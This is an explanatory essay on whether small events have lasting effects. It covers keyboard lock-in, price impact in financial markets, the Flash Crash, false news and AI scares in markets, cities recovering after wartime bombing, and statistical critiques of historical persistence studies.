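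Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 with *The Fable of the Keys*. They traced the Navy report and found that it compared groups of typists who differed at the start and measured their progress inconsistently. Dvorak, who stood to gain from the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and probably had a hand in this one. A more careful test for the US government in 1956 retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Ten QWERTY typists then received extra training too, and they improved more than the Dvorak group. Later ergonomic studies found that Dvorak's layout was faster by a few per cent at most.

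They also made an economic argument that doesn't depend on any typing test. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large company could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit, regardless of what other offices did. None did, which is good evidence that the gain was small, or at least that employers believed it was.

Liebowitz and Margolis therefore seriously weaken the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but they do much less to weaken the claim that luck chose it. In Arthur's model, chance has the most influence when two layouts are about equally good, as the top row of the table above shows. David's history explains why a standard would emerge and last. It cannot show that a different layout would have won if, say, another company had signed Sholes, because the typewriter's history happened only once and there are no alternative histories to compare it with.

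The French AZERTY and German QWERTZ keyboards are adaptations of the American layout and leave most of its letters where they were. They show that the exact order of the letters was not inevitable, but they are not independent reruns of history. The economist Neil Kay argued in 2013 that QWERTY would win every time if history ran again, because Sholes's arrangement was unusually good at separating the typewriter's arms for letters that often occur together. If Kay is right, QWERTY was chosen for a good reason that stopped mattering when the arms disappeared. Luck would then have had little to do with the choice, and lock-in would explain only why people still type on it.

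## How financial markets absorb or magnify small shocks

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that somebody would have profited from correcting a costly mistake in keyboard design. Their argument is stronger for financial markets, where a trader can profit from a mistaken price within seconds and without persuading anyone else to change, so small disturbances to prices usually fade. But sometimes the traders who would normally correct a price withdraw, or sell along with everyone else, and then a modest event can move prices a long way.

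### Why prices tend to come back

Suppose well-informed traders think a share is worth 100 dollars, and someone who has just inherited money buys enough shares to push the price to 100.50. A trader can sell at 100.50, wait for the buying to stop and buy back at 100, making 50 cents a share, or more if the price had risen further. This selling pushes the price back down, so the opportunity disappears as traders take it.

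The correction is safer when the same asset trades in two places. Menkveld (2017) describes traders who buy in a market where somebody is selling heavily and quickly resell in other markets. This arbitrage in effect connects the seller to buyers in those other markets, so no single market has to absorb the whole sale.

Arbitrage corrects large pricing errors better than tiny ones. If a purchase moves a share's price from 100 dollars to 100.02, nobody can say which price is right, and trading to reverse the move may cost more than 2 cents a share. Other traders also can't tell whether the buyer is investing an inheritance or knows good news about the company. Since some buyers do know something, every purchase is slight evidence that the share is worth more, and part of the rise may last.

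### How far a trade moves the price

A purchase tends to push the price up and a sale tends to push it down. This is price impact. For small trades, economists expect it to grow in proportion to the size of the trade. For larger ones it grows with the square root of the size, according to a rule that holds in many markets:

average price move = c × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the number of shares in the order, V is the number traded in a day, σ is the share's typical daily price variation, and c is a constant. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, found that c averaged 0.842 for shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Suppose a company's shares cost 50 dollars each, their price typically varies by 2 per cent a day, and 10 million of them are traded daily.

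| Shares bought | Part of the day's volume | Average rise | In cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.17% | 8 |
| 400,000 | 4% | 0.34% | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.53% | 27 |

Quadrupling the size of an order only doubles its impact, so small orders move the price more per share than large ones. For a single share the formula gives 0.03 cents, but the true figure is probably lower because the formula overstates the impact of very small trades. Prices move in whole cents, so most purchases of one share don't change the price, but occasionally one buys the last share on offer at the current price and raises the price by a cent.

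These purchases slightly raise the chance of a higher close, because buying pushes the price up on average. If the share was otherwise equally likely to end the day higher or lower, and the effect on the price lasted until the close, buying 100,000 shares would raise the chance of a higher close to about 53 per cent. Buying one share would add at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

Physicists had disagreed about whether the exponent is exactly one half everywhere or varies from market to market. Sato and Kanazawa used records of every order in Tokyo from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that let them follow each trader. Large investors usually split an order into many small ones, so they treated successive orders in the same direction by the same trader as a single order. They counted each stock separately before and after a change to the trading system, which gave them 2,299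 cases.

The measured exponent averaged 0.489. To check whether the gap from 0.5 was real, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that followed the square root exactly, apart from random noise, and measured them in the same way. The simulation also gave 0.489, with nearly as much variation between shares. The gap therefore seems to come from the measurement method, and the corrected average is 0.500. Two older theories predict that the exponent depends on how widely order sizes vary, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such relation. The test is thorough but covers only one exchange.

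*The "double" square-root law* (2025), also based on Tokyo data, adds that the impact of each small order fades with the inverse square root of time. An order's impact after a hundred minutes is a tenth of its impact after one minute. This decay also explains the rule for large orders. If a trader buys in equal pieces, one a minute, the combined impact after n pieces is proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n, which is roughly 2√n.

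After 100 pieces, the sum of their effects on the price is 18.6. If the trader then stops, it falls to 8.3 after another 100 minutes. If the same rule held for about 10,000 minutes, or five weeks of trading, the sum would fall to 1, or 5 per cent of its peak. An order therefore changes the price for a while, but most of its own effect disappears.

### When money moves the whole market

This fading applies to single shares, which have close substitutes. A trader who thinks one oil company is overpriced can sell its shares and buy another's. The whole stock market has no close substitute, so arbitrage may be much weaker there.

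*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that each dollar investors move into shares raises the market's total value by about 5 dollars. At that rate, a government fund that bought 10 per cent of all US shares would raise prices by around 50 per cent. Most economic models imply that the market absorbs money far more easily, and *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (Koijen, 2022) gives their standard prediction for the same purchase as a rise of less than 1 per cent.

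The rules that funds follow may explain how markets magnify small shocks. Suppose one fund owns the entire stock market and must keep 80 per cent of its money in shares. It has 80 dollars in shares and 20 in bonds. A saver gives it 1 more dollar. The fund now needs more shares, but nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises until shares are again 80 per cent of the fund's holdings. At that point the shares are worth 84 dollars and the bonds and cash 21, for a total of 105. The extra dollar has added 4 dollars to the value of the market. Real funds have some freedom to sell when prices rise, which reduces the effect.

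The evidence that flows of money move share prices is hard to judge because money often flows into shares on good news, which would raise prices anyway. Gabaix and Koijen tried to avoid this problem by studying the idiosyncratic decisions of very large investors, which affect total demand but have little to do with shared news. Their method works only if they have completely removed the part of those decisions that investors have in common. In a 2023 revision, they still estimated that each dollar invested in shares raises the market's total value by about 5 dollars.

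*This piece is proving to have legs* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the worry that the hypothesis implies excess returns, because patient investors should be able to profit by trading against flows that push prices far from value. But the profit may be too small to attract many of them. If an inflow permanently raises all prices by 5 per cent and leaves dividends unchanged, a dividend yield of 2 per cent falls to 1.9 per cent. Few investors would leave the market for a tenth of a percentage point a year, so this mispricing could last much longer than a 50-cent error in the price of one share.

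Even if Gabaix and Koijen are right, small flows have small effects. One person's 100 dollars would add 500 dollars to the value of a market worth 60 trillion, and it would take 120 billion to move prices by 1 per cent. The trades of millions of savers acting independently would mostly cancel out, as the choices of undecided voters do, so a large move needs something that leads many of them to trade in the same direction.

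### How the Flash Crash grew

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell about 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the report by the regulators that investigated, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greek government debt had already helped to push the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies down about 2.5 per cent. The event began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Buyers' standing offers for these contracts had shrunk from nearly 6 billion dollars that morning to 2.65 billion by 2:30.

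At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had earlier made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while this sale took 20 minutes.

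The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders and other intermediaries. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Meanwhile, they were trading enormous numbers of contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it followed volume, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

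Buyers' standing offers for E-mini futures had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price dropped 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in them for five seconds. Some sellers held back, buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) puts the whole fall at 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes and the rise at 6.4 per cent in the next 23.

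A second crisis began in individual shares as the E-mini was recovering. Firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price changes, and many paused at once. Orders to buy or sell at any price were then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for 100,000 dollars. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

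The square-root rule gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall was amplification. In the three days before, traders exchanged about 2.4 million E-mini contracts a day, and each day's high and low prices differed by about 1.5 per cent. If that range approximates daily variation and the Tokyo constant applies, a sale of 75,000 contracts should lower the price by about 0.2 per cent. The actual fall was more than twenty times as large.

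In published research, Kirilenko and colleagues explain why the usual absorption failed. The intermediaries in the E-mini together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the sale was for 75,000. As prices fell, high-frequency traders kept buying small amounts and quickly reselling them, a strategy that works when other buyers soon follow. In the 2014 version of the paper, the researchers conclude that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Arbitrage between markets also weakened. INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of a French business school, reports that the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were the first to crash.

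The sale was not a tiny perturbation, since no trader had changed a position by so much in one day that year. The choice of program was a much smaller matter, but a program that slowed down as the price fell would probably have avoided most of the crash. Even so, this choice had little lasting effect on the general level of prices. Most shares were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down, with much of that loss occurring before the sale began.

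### Two false headlines

False news is a cleaner test of whether markets absorb small shocks, because it contains no information about what companies are worth. Once people know the news is false, any lasting change in prices must come from the disturbance itself.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent, a loss of some 136 billion dollars. Reporters at the White House could see at once that there had been no explosions, and the index was back where it started within about six minutes.

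The second case began with a television interview on 7 April 2025, when shares were falling over President Donald Trump's new tariffs. A Fox News presenter asked Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett replied noncommittally. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, describes how accounts on the social network X turned his reply into a claim that Trump was considering a pause. According to Michigan Public (2025), an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, analysts on the television channel CNBC discussed it, and the news agency Reuters published it, citing CNBC. Each step made the claim look better supported, though no one had new evidence.

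In 2025, share values swung by 2.4 trillion dollars between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m. on a false report that Trump would pause tariffs. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) puts the swing at 8 per cent in about half an hour. Prices fell back after the White House called the tariff story fake news.

The false claim about explosions in 2013 was far more alarming than the one about tariffs in 2025, but it moved prices about an eighth as much. The market was calm in 2013, and traders could check the story quickly. In 2025 investors were desperate for exactly this news, and the only people who could refute it took longer to do so.

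Two days after the false report, Trump did announce a 90-day delay for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose by more than 9 per cent that day. The traders who believed the rumour had judged the value of a pause about right. Nobody has shown that the brief rally influenced Trump's decision, though an official who saw it would have learned how much investors wanted a pause. If it did influence him, the misquotation mattered far more than its half-hour effect on the market suggests.

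### AI scares in 2026

Other small items of news have moved prices for longer. On 12 February 2026 Algorhythm Holdings, a former karaoke company worth about 6 million dollars, announced that its AI software let customers carry 300 to 400 per cent more freight without a matching increase in staff. SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the 'AI Scare Trade'* reports that an index of US trucking shares fell 6.6 per cent. C.H. Robinson, a large freight broker, lost 15 per cent after being down 24 per cent earlier in the day, and the Danish logistics company DSV lost 11 per cent.

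C.H. Robinson recovered only partly. Its shares had peaked at 203.34 dollars on 6 February, so after the fall they can't have closed above about 173. According to Barchart, they were at 186.43 in April before falling to 167.21 on disappointing quarterly results. In June they were 9 per cent below the February peak. They had gained 15.1 per cent since the start of the year, compared with 24.3 per cent for a fund of transport shares. The announcement may account for some of that gap, but prices alone can't separate its effect from that of the April results or anything else that happened in those months.

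The fall in freight shares also probably didn't depend on the karaoke company. Fear of AI had already hit software makers, insurance brokers and wealth managers, and property shares had plunged the day before without a clear trigger. A Citigroup analyst doubted that Algorhythm would disrupt the freight industry but thought it quite likely that someone would. Freight shares were so vulnerable that if Algorhythm had said nothing, another announcement might well have had a similar effect within weeks.

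In February 2026 a small firm, Citrini Research, published a 7,000-word scenario set in June 2028, in which AI agents replace many office workers and consumer spending collapses. On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell more than 1 per cent. The Edge Singapore reports that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone, which the scenario mentions, each fell at least 6 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

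It is unclear how much of this the scenario caused. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) notes that uncertainty about trade policy contributed. IBM fell 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, but Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) attributes this to new features that the AI company Anthropic announced for its coding tool, Claude Code. The heavy losses among companies that Citrini named are better evidence of the scenario's influence, but Citrini named them because they seemed exposed to AI, so other AI news would have hurt them too.

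The wider market more than recovered, with the S&P 500 going from below its level at the start of the year to about 12 per cent above it on 18 August. Software shares recovered more slowly. In *Software Stocks Soar in Rotational Trade*, Bleeker (2026) still described them as "beaten-down" that day, even as some jumped by 5 to 7 per cent. S&P Global, which rates debt and sells financial data, had lost about 40 billion dollars in value in ten days in February, over fears about a service that brings in about 6 per cent of its revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P Global* (2026) reports that in November the hosts of an investing podcast still thought its shares cheap. So the February fears did not simply reverse, but investors also had nine months of real news about AI to keep them worried.

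IBM's shares also rose sharply on very little news. In early June they had their best two days in records going back to the early 1970s. Axios' *Guess who's a meme stock now?* (2026) traces the rise to online chatter and a months-old video in which Trump praised the company's chief executive and hinted that its shares would go up. Traders were watching for the next company he might favour because his government had bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel the year before and set off a rally.

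### Large moves without news

If markets often amplified small events, some large price moves should have no visible cause. The economists David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers looked for such moves in their 1989 paper *What Moves Stock Prices?* They first estimated that surprises in economic data, such as industrial production and interest rates, explained only about a third of the variation in monthly returns on US shares.

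"What Moves Stock Prices?", a 1989 paper by David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, lists the 50 largest one-day moves in the S&P index since the Second World War, along with the explanations *The New York Times* gave for them. Some had obvious causes, such as the 6.6 per cent fall on the first trading day after President Dwight Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. But on many of the days the newspaper had reported nothing that seemed important enough to explain the move. The paper also measures how prices moved on days of major political and military events. The typical move on those days was about 1.5 per cent, which was larger than the 0.6 per cent of an ordinary day but smaller than the largest unexplained moves.

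This is consistent with small causes but doesn't show that they were responsible. Investors might have been reacting to many modest reports at once, or to information that never reached a newspaper. Gabaix and Koijen would look for a flow of money, which could be large without being news. A fall in prices can also cause more selling, as it did in the E-mini, and grow into a crash much larger than any outside cause.

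Some researchers in the 1980s hoped that unexplained market movements came from deterministic chaos. A simple chaotic system can use just a few equations to produce a series that looks random. To test for this, researchers cut the series into short stretches and count how many pairs of stretches lie within a small distance of each other. The count grows as a power of that distance, and the power reflects how many variables the system needs. As the stretches get longer, the power keeps rising if the series is pure noise but levels off if it comes from simple chaos.

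The economists José Scheinkman and Blake LeBaron applied methods of this kind to US share returns in 1989 and found that the returns were not independent random draws. David Hsieh showed in 1991 that shifts between calm and volatile periods explained this better than chaos did. He tried to forecast returns from the most similar past periods, which would work in a simple chaotic system, but did no better than by assuming that returns were unpredictable.

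Arbitrage is a reason to expect this result, because if a simple equation predicted the next hour's prices, traders would use it and their trades would remove the pattern. However, the result rules out only chaos with few variables. The atmosphere is extremely sensitive to small disturbances, but it has so many variables that these tests would probably not detect chaos in a weather record of similar length. Prices could be just as sensitive, with no pattern that anyone could detect or trade on.

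### A changed path and a changed level

Almost any trade changes the path of prices. If someone buys one share a second earlier, the next buyer may pay a cent more, and a trading program may respond to the change. The sequence of later trades will differ, probably permanently. But we can infer very little from this about whether the price will be higher or lower six months later.

The trade's direct effect on prices has mostly faded by then, but its indirect effects may not have, since the trade may, for instance, change which news arrives. If an index typically moves by 1 per cent a day, independently each day, it typically moves by about 11 per cent over the 126 trading days in half a year. Two independent versions of those months, one with the trade and one without, would typically end about 16 per cent apart. That is an upper limit, because some causes of price changes, such as a central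 bank's response to inflation that is already under way, would be much the same in both. The direction of the difference would be unpredictable.

A short-lived price can also have lasting effects on those who trade at it. In the Flash Crash the exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades, so someone who sold a share 50 per cent too cheaply could not get the money back. Borrowing makes this worse, because a lender can force a sale before the price recovers. One trader who joined the rise in IBM posted that he had bet 60,000 dollars, all of it borrowed. A ten-minute swing could have ruined him, even if IBM's price that evening was what it would have been without the swing.

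## Whether cities and institutions return to their old path after a shock

A share price can recover from a bad trade within minutes. Cities and institutions change more slowly, and some have suffered far worse shocks, so researchers can check decades later whether they returned to the path they would otherwise have followed. If a city regains its old size after losing half its buildings, one family's delayed move there should hardly affect its size in the long run.

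Suppose that a town with more than 5,000 people attracts shops and employers until it has about 20,000, while a town with fewer loses them and shrinks to a village of 1,000. Economists call these two stable sizes multiple equilibria. If a war drives away 14,000 of the town's 20,000 people, the remaining 6,000 are enough for it to grow back, but if 16,000 leave, it becomes a village for good. One family's move decides the outcome only when the town has almost exactly 5,000 people.

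Recovery from a huge shock therefore suggests that any dividing line between resting points is far away and that smaller shocks of the same kind will fade. Failure to recover is weaker evidence about small events. It suggests that another resting point exists, but a small event can determine where a city or institution settles only near the dividing line.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, applied this reasoning to the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War. If cities grow by random steps, a bombed city should stay smaller than it would have been, but if a city's size depends on lasting advantages, such as a harbour or a wide plain, a bombed city should grow back.

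"Bones, Bombs, and Break Points" estimates how the growth of 303 Japanese cities from 1947 to 1960 depended on their growth from 1940 to 1947. To separate bombing from other wartime changes, it uses only the part of wartime growth predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per head. A coefficient of 0 would mean that cities made up none of their losses by 1960, and −1 that they made up all of them. The estimate was −1.048.

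Davis and Weinstein allowed for growth between 1925 and 1940, because some bombed cities may have been growing fast before the war and continued afterwards. On their estimates, a city that the bombing had made 20 per cent smaller relative to the others would have regained about 15 of those 20 points by 1960 and the rest by 1965 (coefficients of −0.76 and −1.03). Government rebuilding money explains little of this recovery. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth that ranged from 55 to 96 per cent.

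Returning refugees could explain much of the recovery, since most of the population loss came from people who had fled. In the cities where bombing killed anyone, it killed only about 1 per cent of the people on average. But the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, and both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima did so somewhat later. A follow-up paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004), found that a bombed city typically recovered even the specific industries it had before the bombing.

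Recovery doesn't prove that only one stable outcome was possible, though. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a later block-by-block study of Hiroshima, found that the destroyed centre was the main hub of business again within five years, and that the natural and other advantages it measured could not explain this recovery. People may have rebuilt there because, even after the bombing, they still expected everyone else to. If so, another district could have served equally well as the centre.

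Davis and Weinstein also acknowledge that a city might face both temporary and lasting shocks. The bombing is evidence about shocks that destroy buildings and scatter people, but it is much weaker evidence about small, lasting changes, such as a founder's choice of where to put a factory. Those changes could still rearrange cities over centuries.

A city can recover overall while some areas remain worse off. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research on the firebombing of Tokyo that found slightly worse social and economic conditions in harder-hit areas decades later, although the city as a whole had recovered.

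### Vietnam and Laos

Japan was an industrial country with the means to rebuild. In a very poor country, people who lose their homes and tools may be too poor to save, so they can't replace them and stay poor. This is a poverty trap, and its threshold is a dividing line like the one in the town example.

In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) looked for such traps in 584 districts. About 70 per cent of the bombs and other munitions fell on a tenth of them, and in Quang Tri province only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. The United States did not choose its targets at random, so Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, where the fighting was heaviest, to estimate the effect of bombing. Foreign powers negotiated that line in 1954 and could as easily have settled on the 16th or the 18th,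 so a district's distance from it had little to do with its economic prospects.

"The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam" reports no robust harm from US bombing to poverty rates, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density by 2002. Consumption in heavily bombed districts was still somewhat lower in 1992–93 but then grew faster. One reason may be that the state invested more in those regions in the early 1980s, so they did not recover entirely on their own.

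Comparing districts within Vietnam also can't detect a loss that the whole country shared. Miguel and Roland note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which did not suffer the war, though the two countries differ in many other ways. The exact estimates published in 2011 are also out of date, because the paper's replication files include a corrigendum that corrects the mapped positions of districts, which the distance measure depends on, and the record of which districts had belonged to South Vietnam.

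Neighbouring Laos seems to have fared worse. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) describes lasting harm from the bombing there between 1964 and 1975, whereas Japan, Germany and Vietnam recovered. But unexploded bombs still make it dangerous to farm or build in Laos. The shock never really ended, so the continuing harm is not evidence that Laos crossed a dividing line.

### Places that did not go back

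Many North American cities began where falls or rapids interrupted a river. Boats had to stop there, and people carried the goods overland to the next navigable stretch, a practice called portage. These sites attracted traders, warehouses and, later, water-powered mills. Railways, canals and steam engines then made the original advantages obsolete.

*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) examines whether portage sites, where boats had to stop and cargo was carried overland, lost their importance once boats no longer had to stop there. It covers sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest, many of them on the fall line, where rivers in the south-east drop to the coastal plain. The falls are useful for research because geology, not the quality of the surrounding land, determined where boats had to stop along a river. The sites are still important, and according to the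 working paper, *Portage*, their importance has increased. If only old warehouses and roads had kept people there, the advantage should have faded as these wore out. Bleakley and Lin attribute the persistence to increasing returns, because people and firms gain from being near one another.

This is lock-in, but luck had little to do with it. Anyone with a map of the rivers in 1700 could have guessed where many of the towns would be, because the falls made those sites much more likely to become towns. The towns then remained after the original reason for choosing the sites was gone.

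The first choice of location was easier to overturn for Germany's main air hub, which was in Berlin before the war until the country's division moved it to Frankfurt. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, treat division and reunification in 1990 as a natural experiment. If location depended only on each city's present advantages, reunification should have brought the hub back to Berlin, but they found no sign that it did. Their published version, *History and industry location* (2011), describes the move to Frankfurt as a shift from one steady state to another.

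A made-up example shows how an airline's hub could stay in either Frankfurt or Berlin. Suppose a hub in Berlin would earn the airline 20 million euros a year more than one in Frankfurt. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that advantage is worth 400 million euros today. If a new hub costs a billion euros, an airline already in Frankfurt stays there, and it would move only for an advantage of more than 50 million a year. If the hub had been in Berlin all along, a 20 million advantage for Frankfurt would not have moved it either.

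The partition of Germany, a large shock, moved the hub from Berlin. A small event might have mattered more in the years just after the war, when West Germany needed a new hub and several of its cities could have become one. A sceptic could add that Berlin had changed between 1938 and 1990 and may have permanently lost some of its old advantages.

The length of a shock may matter as much as its size. The bombing of Japan was over within months, while people still remembered where everything had been and who owned it, but Germany's division lasted four decades. After Rome withdrew from Britain, towns there collapsed, while those in France survived. *Persistence* (Voth, 2020), a survey of research on history's long-run effects, describes a study by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch which found that when towns grew again in medieval Britain, they tended to be in better places, with access to rivers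 or the coast. French towns stayed where the Romans had left them, because nobody took on the one-off expense of moving, and later grew less as a result.

### Why political choices are hard to undo

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets are. A dissatisfied customer can buy another product, but a law binds everyone, so nobody can try the alternative alone. Those in power can rewrite the rules in their own favour. Voters often can't tell whether a policy has failed, because its goals are vague and many other things affect the result. Politicians seldom plan far beyond the next election, and constitutions are deliberately hard to amend.

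In many countries, for example, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Such a scheme is easy to start, since there are many workers and few people yet entitled to a pension. It is much harder to leave, because more people earn a claim on it each year. If workers contribute 10 per cent of their wages and the government wants each generation to save for itself instead, one generation must pay 10 per cent for current pensioners and perhaps another 10 per cent for its own old age.

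Pierson therefore argued that early events matter most in politics, as they do in Arthur's model of competing technologies. A lobbyist's objection might kill a pension bill in the year a government proposes it, but if the bill passes, a mass protest 40 years later may not end the scheme.

### When choices are unusually open

Political scientists call the moments when an institution could develop in several ways critical junctures. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined them in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) as relatively short periods in which people's choices are substantially more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period is short compared with how long its effects last, as when two years of constitution-writing shape the next fifty.

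Under their definition, a crisis in which a monarchy nearly fell and then recovered is still a critical juncture, even though nothing changed. This keeps historians from finding junctures only where change followed, but it also requires them to show that the people in charge had real alternatives and what would probably have followed from each. A juncture is also specific to an institution, so the same year may be critical for a country's party system and uneventful for its courts.

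The fresh-draw formula, 2p(1−p), shows why such periods matter. If an institution has a 99 per cent chance of surviving an ordinary year, redrawing that year's chance events has only about a 2 per cent chance of changing whether it survives. If its chance of surviving a crisis is 60 per cent, a redraw has a 48 per cent chance of changing the outcome. The formula doesn't cover which events can cause a fresh draw, though. Capoccia and Kelemen focus mainly on decisions by influential people, so on their account a sneeze would matter mostly by affecting one of those decisions.

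Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on conditions before the crisis. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), they argue that small initial differences between societies can send them in opposite directions at a critical juncture. Their main example is the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s and made workers scarce. In western Europe, peasants used this scarcity to win more freedom. In the east, landlords had somewhat larger estates and were slightly better organised, and they eventually tightened their control, making serfdom harsher.

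The argument is plausible but hard to test, because any two regions differ in hundreds of ways and we pick out the ones that seem to matter after seeing the outcome. Historians also point to western demand for eastern grain, which gave landlords a reason to keep workers on their estates. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the initial differences had shifted the odds before the plague arrived, so rerunning history with slightly different weather might have produced the same division.

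Ottoman armies pillaged parts of Austria in 1529 and 1683. Voth recounts a study by Christian Ochsner and Felix Roesel, who found that the pillaged towns were no more right-wing than others in the twentieth century. After the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005, its support grew more in those towns than elsewhere. The campaign had revived an old memory, but someone who compared only the pillaging with recent votes would conclude that hostility had lasted for more than three centuries.

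### Whether the past persists for centuries

Economists have published many studies that link conditions in a place centuries ago to conditions there today. In one of the best known, Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson argued in 2001 that European settlers built worse institutions in colonies where disease killed many of them, and that these places are poorer today as a result. If such findings are right, some early differences last for centuries.

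Some differences in wealth between places clearly persist. Voth reports that countries' income per person in 1500 accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in income per person in 1998. But persistence alone doesn't show that early events had lasting effects. A good harbour could have made a town rich in 1500 and still be making it rich now, in which case the town would probably have become rich even if its early history had gone differently.

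The economist Morgan Kelly raised a more basic doubt in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble one another, so data from 250 towns contain far less information than 250 independent observations. Two unrelated features that both vary gradually across a map will often seem connected, as will two unrelated quantities that drift over time.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, illustrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town two unrelated values, chosen so that neighbouring towns had similar ones. A standard test should wrongly find a connection between the two about 5 per cent of the time, but it did so 38 per cent of the time. By their figures, the 250 towns held about as much information as 12 independent ones.

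They then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies, using flexible controls for location and a test that compares a few large regions instead of many small ones. Only two of the 30 results were still significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The table shows some of the 30 results. Each figure is the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed.

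| Claimed link | Original test | Conley and Kelly's test |
|---|---|---|
| Settler deaths and income in former colonies | under 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Slave raids and distrust in Africa | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and income today | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| Protestantism and literacy in Prussia | under 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Medieval pogroms and later antisemitism in Germany | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| The Inquisition and present-day Spain | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

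Voth, who co-wrote the study of pogroms, had replied to Kelly's first version in 2020. He objected that Kelly had tested only one of the study's five measures of antisemitism, the one that made the result look weakest, and had used the simplest calculation in each paper, ignoring later ones that allow for location. In the Prussian study, random noise predicted literacy better than Protestantism did in 56 per cent of simulations with the simplest calculation, but in only 1 per cent once Voth included the original controls.

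Conley and Kelly's later test largely meets the second objection, because they chose calculations with the full set of controls. The Prussian result still weakened, mainly because its uncertainty grew. Their location controls reduced its estimated size by only about a sixth, but they compared five large regions instead of treating 452 counties as nearly independent. With so few regions, even a real effect has to be very strong to pass the test. Conley and Kelly accept this, and write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, but that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

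The evidence on settler deaths supports the original claim less well. Adding three location controls cut the estimated effect by more than half, and the effect failed both the ordinary test and the stricter one.

Voth was right that the problem extends beyond history. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) found that it could affect 63 of the 131 observational papers that five leading economics journals published in 2023. Müller and Watson (2024) showed in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* that when values drift strongly across a map, false links can still appear significant after the usual corrections. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software that detects such drift and adjusts for it using Müller and Watson's remedy.

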